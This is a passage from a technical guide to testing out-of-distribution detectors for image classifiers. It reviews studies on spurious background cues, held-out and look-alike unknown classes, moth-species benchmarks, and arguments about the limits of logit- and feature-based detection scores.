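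A tester can check the search method by planting a known cue in the training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) did this with five cues in sound recordings. The classifiers learned to rely on four of them. The method clearly identified three of those four, and for the other it reported a continuous sound instead of wind. It raised no false alarms. However, a method that finds loud, deliberately planted cues may still miss subtle natural ones.

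**Background-only images.** The most direct check is to run the classifier on images of the surroundings with no object in them. When Ming and colleagues did this with their Waterbirds networks, the networks classified 19.3% of empty land scenes and 93.9% of empty water scenes as waterbirds. The same images can also serve as test inputs for the detector.

### Collecting images that keep the feature

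In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) carried out the whole procedure on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each class, they split the contribution of the network's features to the class logit into components that vary separately across the training images. A program then altered a plain grey image to maximise one component. For the class "hummingbird", maximising one component produced a picture of a bird feeder. Bird feeders were visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images.

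A person looked at ten components per class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 suspect features remained, in 233 classes. The researchers then searched a collection of 9 million photographs for images that contained a suspect feature but no object of the corresponding class, and added some from the photo site Flickr. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 images for each of 100 features.

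Two choices limit the dataset's use as an OOD test. Neuhaus and colleagues checked only that the class linked to the feature was absent, so some images show another known class, such as a bee on a bird feeder. They also kept only images that at least two of four classifiers had assigned to the wrong class. This selection makes the dataset good for comparing how strongly classifiers rely on known features, but the miss rate will probably be higher on it than on ordinary photographs of bird feeders.

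*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) uses test sets built in two other ways. Each picture in UrbanCars combines a car, a second object and a background, which usually all come from the city or all from the country. The test images keep the second object and the background but leave out the car. For Animals MetaCoCo, the researchers sorted photographs of 26 kinds of animals by surroundings, using eight categories such as grass, snow and water. They trained on 24 of the animals and tested with photographs of the other two in the same kinds of surroundings.

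*Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) proposes generating pictures of the misleading feature, which is quicker than filtering photographs from the internet. However, generated images may have flaws that a detector could pick up. Anthony and Kamnitsas avoided generators for this reason when they removed rulers.

Whatever the source, the tester should observe four rules:

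1. **Inspect every image for known classes.** A photograph of a lake may contain a distant duck, which would make it in-distribution.
2. **Match the processing.** If the training images are composites, the tester should paste the boat onto the lake with the same software. Otherwise a detector may succeed by noticing that the image has no pasted edges.
3. **Include unknown objects as well as empty scenes.** The two may differ in difficulty, so they need separate miss rates.
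4. **Choose the images before running the detector.** Keeping only those that fool it would inflate the miss rate, and dropping the hardest would lower it.

### What Ming and colleagues tested

Ming and colleagues ran the first systematic study of how spurious correlation affects OOD detection. They trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on three tasks. They repeated each experiment four times and used the energy score in their main tests.

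The Waterbirds experiment compared training sets with 50%, 70% and 90% of birds on the matching background. At 50%, background and class are unrelated. The spurious inputs were empty land and water scenes, and the conventional ones came from one dataset of house numbers and two of scenes.

The second task was the hair-colour test, which uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In the training set, 82.9% of grey-haired people were men, and the networks labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired.

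In ColorMNIST, the known classes were the handwritten digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds. Red and purple went with 0, and green and pink with 1. The spurious inputs were other digits on the same colours. Ming and colleagues give the correlation for each colour separately, as 0.25, 0.35 or 0.45. Each digit had two matching colours, so 50%, 70% or 90% of the digits had a matching background.

The table gives the FPR95 for two of the tasks, with standard deviations for the spurious inputs. The figures for conventional inputs are averages over three datasets.

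| Images with matching background | Waterbirds, spurious | Waterbirds, conventional | ColorMNIST, spurious | ColorMNIST, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 59.9% ± 12.4 | 19.2% | 5.4% ± 1.8 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% ± 13.1 | 37.4% | 13.5% ± 1.9 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% ± 12.5 | 51.3% | 30.5% ± 10.4 | 7.6% |

On CelebA, the FPR95 was 71.3% for bald men and 13.9% for conventional inputs.

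### How far correlation explains the misses

Ming and colleagues conclude that stronger correlation in the training data severely worsens detection. The Waterbirds results support this less clearly than the averages suggest. The detector missed 59.9% of the spurious inputs even when the background was uncorrelated with the class, so correlation cannot be the whole cause. A photo of an empty lake resembles the training images simply because many of them show lakes.

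The increase from 59.9% to 74.2% is also uncertain. With four runs at each level and standard deviations of about 12 or 13 points, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the 14-point increase could be due to chance. The miss rate hardly changed between the 70% and 90% levels.

The effect was larger for conventional inputs. Their FPR95 rose from 19.2% to 51.3%, so the gap between spurious and conventional inputs shrank from 41 points to 23. Correlation seems to have made this detector worse in general, not just on familiar backgrounds. One possible reason is that a network that relies on the background gives low scores to birds in unusual places, which lowers the threshold for inputs of every kind.

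ColorMNIST provides better evidence for the effect of correlation. The FPR95 on spurious inputs rose from 5.4% to 13.5% and then to 30.5%, and both increases from 5.4% are large compared with the variation between runs. Average accuracy on known digits was at least 99.97% throughout, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the increase. The images are very simple, however, and the effect may be smaller or larger on photographs.

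For CelebA, Ming and colleagues compared only two levels of correlation. Reducing the correlation from about 80% to 70% changed the FPR95 from 71.3% to 70.2%, well within the variation between runs. The test images are also questionable, because a man labelled bald may still have grey hair at the sides, which would make "grey" a reasonable answer. Zohrabi and colleagues note that CelebA is known for label errors.

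The Waterbirds test has a different gap, because its spurious inputs are backgrounds with no object in them. Ming and colleagues, however, introduce the problem with a boat on water. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) reuses the same scenes, and Regmi follows the same design. A detector could do well on all these tests by rejecting pictures with no foreground object, but it would then accept the boat as in-distribution.

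### Five scores on the same tasks

Ming and colleagues then compared five post-hoc scores: softmax confidence, ODIN, energy, Mahalanobis distance and the Gram matrix score. The Gram matrix score records which of a network's features tend to be active together on training images and measures how far a new image departs from those patterns. Each cell below gives the FPR95 for spurious inputs, then for conventional ones, when the training data contain a strong correlation.

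| Score | ColorMNIST (90% matching) | Waterbirds (70%) | CelebA (about 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.0% / 3.2% | 74.7% / 47.5% | 83.7% / 22.6% |
| ODIN | 38.1% / 1.9% | 77.3% / 34.1% | 81.1% / 11.5% |
| Energy | 30.5% / 7.7% | 74.2% / 37.4% | 71.3% / 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 15.0% / 0.04% | 69.4% / 0.8% | 78.8% / 2.3% |
| Gram matrix | 4.3% / 0.05% | 58.3% / 0.7% | 81.2% / 3.1% |

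The Mahalanobis score missed only 0.8% of conventional Waterbirds inputs, but it missed 69.4% of spurious inputs to the same networks. That was only about 5 percentage points fewer than softmax confidence missed.

In the paper's results for spurious inputs, the Gram matrix score did better than Mahalanobis on two of the three tasks, although the text names Mahalanobis as the score with the most pronounced improvement. Energy was the best of the five scores on CelebA. Only one of the 15 results for spurious inputs, the Gram matrix score on coloured digits, would meet the 10% limit in the model requirement for the speed-limit reader.

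### A confident answer without any evidence

Ming and colleagues also prove a theorem about why such inputs can receive high confidence. Their model has two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the first makes up a share $\eta$ of the data. The features follow normal distributions whose means have opposite signs in the two classes:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

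An environment $e$ is best understood as a source of data, such as one nature reserve, rather than a single background. In every reserve, the surroundings differ between waterbirds and landbirds, but the size of the difference, $\mu_e$, and the variance, $\sigma_e^2$, vary by reserve.

The proof has four steps.

1. **Combine the surroundings into one number.** The classifier can compute a weighted sum of the environmental features, $s = p \cdot z_e$, where the weights $p$ have length 1. This is the shortcut signal. Its mean is $m = p \cdot \mu_e$ in the first class and $-m$ in the second, and its variance is $\sigma_e^2$.

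2. **Find how much the signal counts as evidence.** The best classifier compares how likely the observed signal is under each class. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\frac{(s+m)^2 - (s-m)^2}{2\sigma_e^2} = \frac{2ms}{\sigma_e^2} = 2\beta s, \qquad \beta = \frac{m}{\sigma_e^2}$$

3. **Add the evidence from the object.** The same calculation applies to the invariant features. Adding the effect of the class frequencies gives the log-odds $L$ and the probability of the first class:

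$$L = \frac{2\,\mu_{\text{inv}} \cdot z_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2} + 2\beta s + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}, \qquad P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

4. **Replace the bird with an unknown object.** Suppose that the object's features $z_{\text{out}}$ are perpendicular to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, so that they favour neither class. The first term of $L$ is then zero, and only the surroundings and the class frequencies remain. For any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, the classifier gives that confidence to an unknown input with the signal

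$$s = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}$$

When the classes are equally common, the logarithm of $\eta/(1-\eta)$ is zero. If the shortcut weight $\beta$ is 1, then $L = 2s$. A signal of 1.5 gives $L = 3$ and a confidence of 95.3%, although the object provides no evidence for either class. A signal of 2.3 gives a confidence of 99.0%.

Such signals can be common. If the mean $m$ and the variance are both 1, 31% of the known images in the first class have a signal above 1.5. An unknown object with an ordinary background for that class would often have a signal that high too.

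The theorem shows that confident OOD inputs exist, but not how many a detector will miss, which also depends on how confident the classifier is about known inputs. Suppose the invariant evidence is a single number with variance 1 and a mean of $a$ in one class and $-a$ in the other. The shortcut signal is as above, and unknown objects have zero invariant evidence but the same backgrounds as known ones. The theorem holds for both $a = 1$ and $a = 3$, but the miss rates differ greatly. If $a = 1$, a softmax threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs lies at about 62%, and the detector misses 88% of the unknown ones. If $a = 3$, confidence on known inputs is so high that the threshold rises above 99.99%, and the detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 unknown inputs.

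The proof also assumes normally distributed features and a linear classifier. It concerns the classifier's probability, so it does not cover scores based on distances between features. Suppose the network has a third feature with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. The classifier ignores this feature because it does not help tell the classes apart. If a boat has a value of 5 on it, the classifier's confidence stays the same, but the boat's squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 25. With three features, 95% of known images have a squared distance below about 7.8 from their class mean, so the detector would refuse the boat.

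A real network may not have such a feature. Training rewards features that separate the known classes and does little to preserve others, which may partly explain why the Mahalanobis score did so poorly on spurious inputs.

### Training the classifier to ignore its surroundings

Several methods try to train a classifier whose answer does not depend on the environment by looking for one that works equally well in every environment. Ming and colleagues show that such a classifier may still use the shortcut. The weight $\beta$ is the same in every environment if $p \cdot \mu_e = \beta\sigma_e^2$ for each one. This gives one linear equation per environment, and a solution exists whenever the environmental means are linearly independent, which requires at least as many environmental features as environments. The resulting classifier, which uses environmental features, can also have a lower loss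 than one that uses only the invariant features.

They tested five such methods with the energy score:

- *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for features on which the same final layer is best in every environment.
- *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) reduces the loss on whichever group has the highest.
- *Risk extrapolation* (REx) penalises differences in loss between environments.
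- *DANN* and *CDANN* train the network to produce features from which a second network cannot recognise the environment.

On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave an FPR95 of 74.2%, and the five methods ranged from 70.8% for Group DRO to 73.8% for REx. The standard deviations were between 11 and 16 points, so none of these differences is reliable. On CelebA, the methods ranged from 68.8% to 72.4%, compared with 71.3% for ordinary training.

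Ming and colleagues think these results agree with their theorem. But the Waterbirds test left little room for improvement. The miss rate was still 59.9% with uncorrelated training data, so a method that removed the whole effect of the correlation might have lowered the miss rate by only about 14 points. A small gain on this test does not show whether a method stopped the classifier from relying on water.

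### Later tests give different rankings

Zohrabi and colleagues tested 11 existing scores on five spurious test sets to compare them with their own method. They used a ResNet-50 network that they had not retrained on each task's images. The table shows the FPR95 for four of the scores at the strongest correlation available in each dataset.

| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet |
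|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.9% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 83.8% | 74.1% |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 83.9% | 57.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.2% | 96.0% | 39.0% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.8% | 94.4% | 42.5% | 79.9% | 70.4% |

The nearest-neighbour score missed only 4.8% of the empty Waterbirds scenes, so these scenes can be detected. The low miss rate may be partly because the researchers did not retrain the network. When they retrained it on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, especially for scores based on features. A supplier whose classifier has been retrained this way therefore cannot rely on the 4.8% figure.

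The same score missed 79.9% of the unknown animals in Animals MetaCoCo. This fits the suspicion that real objects in familiar surroundings are harder to detect than bare backgrounds, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Animals MetaCoCo has 24 known classes instead of two, and some of its unknown animals closely resemble known ones, as a wolf resembles a dog. The nearest-neighbour score missed at most 0.6% of conventional inputs with any of the five training sets.

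Results reported under the same dataset name may not be comparable. Zohrabi and colleagues collected published figures for the CLIP-based score MCM on Waterbirds. Three papers report its FPR95 as 5.9%, 14.5% and 25.7%. MCM does not train on Waterbirds, so differences in training cannot explain the spread. The papers may have used different images, captions or settings. A supplier should therefore run all candidate detectors on one fixed set of images instead of comparing figures from separate papers.

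### Skin images with ink marks and rulers

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion or photograph it beside a ruler. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* cites a dermatology study in which such ink marks raised a network's melanoma scores for *nevi*, or moles, so that it labelled more harmless moles as melanoma. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* also describes this problem and reports a significant drop in specificity, the share of harmless lesions that a classifier labels harmless.

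Both papers describe the effect on the diagnosis, not on an OOD detector. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested detectors on skin images with rulers. They trained networks to separate nevi from other lesions on 90% of a set of 1,403 images without rulers, held back the rest for testing, and used 250 images with rulers as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax confidence performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 49.3% for one network and 51.9% for another. The rulers sometimes raised the confidence instead of lowering it. A Mahalanobis score computed from an early layer did better, at 76.9% and 72.5%.

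These images still show known classes, so the ruler is a covariate shift, and the experiment did not test spurious OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis score was also worse than softmax confidence at separating correct diagnoses from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 62.1% and 57.8%, compared with 64.0% and 62.0% for confidence.

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both scores, first refusing images with unusual features and then those the classifier diagnoses with low confidence. In their tests, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer depended on the artefact, but this approach also refused more images. They also found that some diagnoses were correct only when the ruler was in the picture. Accuracy on the accepted images can therefore look good while photographers use rulers and fall when they stop.

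Testing this classifier on spurious OOD inputs would require images that show ink marks or rulers beside something outside its list of classes, such as an insect bite or healthy skin, if the list includes neither. The training data would also have to contain those marks or rulers. The tester could take new photographs, or add ink marks to existing images and include unmarked copies to measure how much the ink changes the detection score.

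## Testing with unknown classes that resemble known ones

A detector may reject boats and empty lakes but still accept a hen as a landbird. The hen differs from the known birds only in details that may not have been necessary for telling the known classes apart. One aircraft classifier that Regmi trained accepts 0.55% of conventional out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs but 47.9% of unknown aircraft types. Testing for this weakness requires unknown classes that look like the known ones. The easiest way to get them is to withhold some of the classes in the training data from the classifier.

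### A classifier that ignores crown colour

Suppose a classifier has two known species that differ only in leg length. Both have brown crowns. An unknown species has the long legs of the second species and differs from it only in its red crown. Let $l$ be −1 for short legs and 1 for long ones, and let $c$ be 0 for a brown crown and 1 for a red one. A linear classifier without a bias term computes the difference between its two logits as

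$$d = w_l\,l + w_c\,c$$

Each training example changes the weight $w_c$ by an amount proportional to $c$. Every training bird has a brown crown, so $c$ is always 0 and $w_c$ keeps its starting value. If that value is zero and $w_l$ is 4, a known long-legged bird and the unknown bird both have $d = 4$ and a confidence of 98.2%. A threshold that accepts 95% of the known birds also accepts 95% of the unknown ones, and the AUROC is 50%. If $w_c$ starts at a random value instead, chance determines whether a red crown raises or lowers the confidence.

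Every score computed from these logits has the same weakness. A score based on features could do better if an earlier layer still records crown colour, but ordinary variation in many other features may hide the difference. Suppose that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that the unknown crown colour lies three standard deviations from the known average. A Mahalanobis score that accepts 95% of known birds then rejects 85% of the unknown ones if crown colour is the only feature, but only about 12% if it is one of 200.

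### Holding out whole classes

A tester can look for such blind spots with a *held-out-class test*:

1. **Choose the classes to hide.** Remove all of their images from the data used to train the classifier, build the detector and set its threshold.
2. **Hide a second group of classes** for tuning the detector's settings.
3. **Train on the remaining classes** with the method planned for the product.
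4. **Measure accuracy, false refusals and misses.** Use new images of the known classes and the images of the first hidden group.
5. **Repeat with other hidden classes.** Report the miss rate for each class as well as the average, because one dangerous look-alike can disappear in an average.

Regmi randomly chose the 10 aircraft types and 46 car types hidden in his tests, and he lists one set for each dataset. His margins of error therefore presumably show how much the results vary between training runs, not between sets of hidden classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) write in *Open-Set Recognition* that the standard practice is to use five different splits.

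The number of hidden classes matters more than the number of photographs when estimating the average miss rate. If the miss rate varies between classes with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average over 10 classes has a standard error of about 8 points, and more photographs of the same 10 classes cannot reduce it. With 46 classes, the standard error falls to about 4 points. With ten splits of the aircraft data, each of the 100 types could be treated as unknown once, but this would require ten training runs.

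A held-out-class test does not normally evaluate the product's classifier, because that classifier learns all the available classes. The results show how well a training method and a score work together, but the product's classifier still needs to be tested with classes from outside the dataset.

### Random or deliberately similar classes

Random hold-outs are suitable if the unknown classes in deployment will resemble the dataset as a whole. But a random draw may contain few classes that closely resemble the known ones, and the result is then a poor measure of performance on the hardest cases. Vaze and colleagues built the *Semantic Shift Benchmark* to control how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. It uses bird, car and aircraft datasets, as well as ImageNet.

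For the birds, people had labelled every image for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues calculated how often each attribute appears in each species, then used these frequencies to compare the species and sort the unknown ones into easy, medium and hard groups. For ImageNet, they chose 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard classes by their distance from the known classes in its tree of categories. The hard ImageNet classes are the SSB-Hard set, on which many detectors do badly.

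The table shows the AUROC of the largest logit for three of the four datasets. "Harder" combines the medium and hard groups for birds and aircraft.

| Dataset | Known classes | Easy unknown classes | Harder unknown classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 32 | 68 | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 30 | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 78.7% | 72.8% |

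The AUROC is 6 to 9 points lower when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. The number of unknown classes matters much less. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000, the AUROC fell by only about 0.6%.

The ImageNet split rates the difficulty of each unknown class by adding up its distances to all 1,000 known classes. An unknown class that closely resembles one known class but is far from all the others would have a large total and could count as easy, even though a single look-alike can cause a detector to miss an input. *CUBE* (2026), a study of insect recognition, observes that an unfamiliar species is typically easy to confuse with only a few known ones. Distance to the nearest known class is therefore a better guide to difficulty than total distance.

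Trees and attribute lists capture only some of what a classifier responds to. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) measures similarity by distance in the biological family tree, on the stated assumption that closer relatives look more alike. But distant relatives can look alike, and a male and female of one species can look very different.

A supplier can add look-alikes that experts already know about. For the speed-limit reader, these include weight-limit and height-limit signs, which also show a number in a red ring. If these signs are not among the classifier's known classes, they belong in the test even if a random draw would not have picked them. The results for classes chosen for their similarity should be compared with the limit for fine-grained inputs, and the results for random classes should be reported separately.

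### Classes that the backbone has already seen

Developers of image classifiers usually start with a backbone already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, then adapt it to their own classes. If a class held out of the second stage was included in the first, the network may already have features for it. The detector will then do better in the test than it would on something new.

Vaze and colleagues found that ImageNet contains classes that overlap with their bird, car and aircraft datasets, so they started from a network trained without labels on Places, a collection of scenes. Regmi starts from an ImageNet network in his aircraft and car tests, so his miss rates may be too low for aircraft and cars that are also absent from ImageNet.

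A risk in these tests is that a network's pretraining data may include the unknown classes. This was the case for the vision transformer in the experiments of Vaze and colleagues, and its detection did not follow the pattern of the other networks.

If the product uses the same backbone and will mostly classify everyday objects, the features learned from prior exposure are a real advantage and not a flaw in the test. A tester can measure how much they help by reporting results separately for classes that were in the pretraining data and classes that were not. If the backbone's supplier does not publish its training data, the safest unseen classes are objects that first appeared after the data were collected.

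### Do better classifiers detect better?

Vaze and colleagues reported that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones, which would simplify the choice of classifier. Across three methods and several small datasets, accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC on unknown ones. Among different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard unknown classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

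Longer training, more varied image alterations and slightly softened labels improved an ordinary classifier, raising the AUROC of its softmax confidence on TinyImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7%. With the largest logit as the score instead, the same classifier was on average level with or slightly ahead of the specialised methods of the time. Some earlier gains credited to new detectors may therefore have come from better training. A fair comparison has to include each classifier's accuracy as well as its miss rate.

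Vaze and colleagues explain the link through *calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence on known inputs are right 80% of the time. Better classifiers might be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a more reliable sign of an unknown class. But calibration only concerns known inputs, so the leg-length classifier can be accurate and perfectly calibrated on its two species and still give the red-crowned bird full confidence.

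Later results support a weaker version of the claim. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports AUROCs 1 to 2 points higher than those of Vaze and colleagues on the bird, car and aircraft tests, with accuracy on the known classes roughly unchanged, so detection can improve without a gain in accuracy. Regmi writes that better accuracy went with better detection in his aircraft and car tests, but his car results include an exception. One training setting has an accuracy of 94.0% and an AUROC of 50.0%, while another has 93.5% and 90.9%. But the accuracy figures are identical to those he gives for a different experiment, so they may be a copying error and are weak evidence either way.

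A supplier can reasonably improve an inaccurate classifier before buying a more elaborate detector. But accuracy cannot replace a measured miss rate, because the correlation between accuracy and detection of unknown classes describes groups of networks on particular test sets and does not show which unknown classes a given network will accept.

### Moths without names

Most insect species have not been scientifically described, so biologists who monitor insects cannot avoid unknown classes. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) presents a large test based on this problem. The test uses moths because ultraviolet lamps attract them to automatic cameras and experts can identify many species from a photograph.

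For each of three regions, Chen and colleagues trained on a list of known species and looked for unknown ones in a larger area that extended the region by 1 degree of latitude and 3 degrees of longitude. Any moth recorded in the larger area but missing from the list counts as a *local unknown*.

| Region | Known species | Local unknown species | Test images, known | Test images, local unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
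| Northeastern North America | 2,497 | 617 | 206,620 | 113,634 |
| Western Europe | 2,603 | 458 | 268,113 | 78,648 |
| Central America | 636 | 1,724 | 18,163 | 111,879 |

Two other sets of unknowns are used for all three regions. One has 95,597 images of 4,662 species found in Australia, which stand in for accidentally introduced species. The other has 35,000 images of animals other than moths, mostly insects. Chen and colleagues expected nearby species to be harder to detect as unknown, and the local sets contain many more species from the same genus as a known moth than the Australian set does.

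They compared 38 methods, including two of their own. Some methods train on additional species or change how the classifier learns, but simple post-hoc scores, particularly softmax confidence and scores derived from it, remained a strong baseline. This agrees with what Vaze and colleagues found on a much smaller and tidier set of classes.

The Central American data also show why a modest miss rate may not be good enough. If a detector accepted 95% of the images of known moth species and 20% of those of local unknown species, which is the model requirement's limit for fine-grained inputs, it would accept about 17,300 known images and 22,400 unknown ones. If the cameras photographed known and unknown species in the same proportions, 56% of the accepted images would get the wrong species name.

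Local unknowns are species that have already been named. To get closer to a real discovery, the team photographed moths on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. This set has 197 images of 133 species absent from the training list. Of these species, 59 are probably new to science (a table caption gives 57), because their DNA differs by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database. The set is so small that a measured miss rate of 20% would have a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, even if all the images were independent.

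### The case against current detectors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better tests and better scores cannot fix the usual approach. A score based on logits measures doubt about which known label fits. A score based on features measures distance from the training images, using features the network learned in order to separate the known classes. Neither is the probability that an input belongs to none of the known classes.

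Their simplest experiment repeats the leg-length example with photographs. They trained a small network to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on dogs. The network could recognise cats without learning what distinguishes them from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

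Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features could, at best, distinguish known images from OOD ones. They trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns to separate the two groups using features from both. A real detector cannot have the OOD features in advance. With four networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle could not clearly separate known images from harder OOD sets such as ImageNet-OOD.

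They then gave the Mahalanobis score a smaller advantage. Using both known and OOD images, they found the main directions in which the features vary and kept only the number of directions that worked best. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, so the features had contained much of the useful information, but the other directions had obscured it. The best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a supplier who does not know what the unknown inputs will look like cannot choose the directions in advance.

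Many ImageNet photographs show more than one object, such as a cup on a desk, and people would accept several labels for them. A classifier is right to be unsure which label to choose, but the images are in-distribution. Li and colleagues found that scores based on uncertainty separated these multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about known images, and uncertainty scores did about as well as chance at telling the two apart.

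In a text experiment, a language network made such mistakes even though it was right 96.3% of the time when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Thresholds on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of normal inputs also accepted more than 92% of inputs from a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question. Li and colleagues report a higher figure for SNLI, but that dataset has the same three classes as the training data. Its inputs are therefore a covariate shift, and accepting them is correct if the network labels them correctly.

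Pretraining on more images gives a network more features and generally improves detection, but the improvement was slow on ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues tested a very large version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on images from the internet. Even with this network, the oracle's AUROC was below 95%, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse.

**Modelling the known inputs.** It might seem that a supplier could avoid these problems by estimating how common each input is among known data and refusing rare ones. Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out:

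$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}$$

The known data determine only the denominator of the last fraction. In an example from the paper, known inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unknown inputs from one with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the known inputs scores numbers near 0 highest and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives lower numbers higher scores and reaches 92.1%. If the unknown inputs had mean −2 instead, the perfect model would still reach 85.5%, but the wrong one would fall to 7.9%.

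### How far the argument reaches

If a known input and an unknown input have the same features, no detector using only those features can tell them apart, because every score computed from them is the same for both. Partial overlap also limits detection. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap that any rule based on the features can achieve between the share of known inputs it accepts and the share of unknown inputs it accepts. A detector that accepts 95% of known inputs must then also accept at least $95\% - \delta$ of unknown ones. If $\delta$ is 30%, that minimum is 65% whatever score the detector uses, and only different features can lower it.

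The proof does not show which features a network will lack. Li and colleagues chose three classes that a network can separate without learning detailed features of animals. A classifier of 100 bird species is far more likely to learn features of crowns, bills and feet, which is partly why Vaze and colleagues use datasets in which all the classes are variants of one category. Their networks reached an AUROC of 79.3% on the harder birds without ImageNet pretraining. That result would be impossible if the features of known and unknown species always overlapped as completely as those of cats and dogs did.

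Adding a single species to the leg-length example can remove the blind spot. The third known species has short legs and a red crown, so the classifier now needs crown colour to separate it from the first. The unknown species has long legs and a red crown, as before. A classifier that separates the three known species might give these values:

| Bird | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
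| Known: short legs, brown crown | (3, 0, 0) | 90.9% | 3.1 |
| Known: long legs, brown crown | (3, 6, 0) | 95.0% | 6.1 |
| Known: short legs, red crown | (3, 0, 6) | 95.0% | 6.1 |
| Unknown: long legs, red crown | (3, 6, 6) | 48.8% | 6.7 |

The unknown bird combines features of two known species, so doubt between known labels is now useful evidence that a bird is unknown. Softmax confidence separates the unknown bird from all three known birds. However, the unknown bird has a higher energy score than any known one, so an energy detector would accept it. A detector therefore needs both the right features and a score that uses them correctly.

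The oracle's error might also be reducible, although the paper calls it "irreducible". The oracle is linear, so a more flexible classifier might separate some inputs that it could not. It also uses one network's fixed features, and another network or further training could supply better ones. The oracle's error of over 5% for DINOv2 is good evidence that pretraining on a huge collection does not automatically remove the overlap, but it is not a limit on every future detector.

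A large pretrained backbone may record crown colour along with thousands of other properties, but nothing in the known data shows which property will distinguish the next unknown species. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for finding new insect species, notes that vision-language models also remain biased towards known classes because they compare each image with a limited list of names.

### What Li and colleagues recommend

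Li and colleagues first ask developers to decide whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. A classifier should usually cope with a noisy image or a scan from another hospital, but training it to be unsure about unfamiliar images can make this harder. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unknown classes but reduced accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.

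For detection, they call adding a class for "anything else" the most natural correction, provided that its training examples represent the unknown inputs the system will meet. They tested this condition by training a classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and an extra class of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Like Bendale and Boult, they doubt that developers can collect representative examples for many applications, such as self-driving cars.

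They also recommend extensive pretraining over many classes, though they note that it does not solve the underlying problem. They advise caution with *ensembles*, which average several networks and use disagreement between them as a warning. With more known training data, the networks tend to agree more, even about inputs from unknown classes.

In the long term, they recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, any such estimate needs an assumption about what the unknown inputs look like. A supplier who can list likely look-alikes, such as weight-limit signs or neighbouring moth species, already has part of that assumption. The supplier can collect images of some look-alikes to choose features and train an extra class, and use images of different ones for the final test.

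## Improving a detector that fails a test

A failed test shows which kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input the detector misses, which largely determines the remedies worth trying. Some remedies change only the detection score, while others require retraining the classifier, which takes more compute and can change its answers on known inputs.

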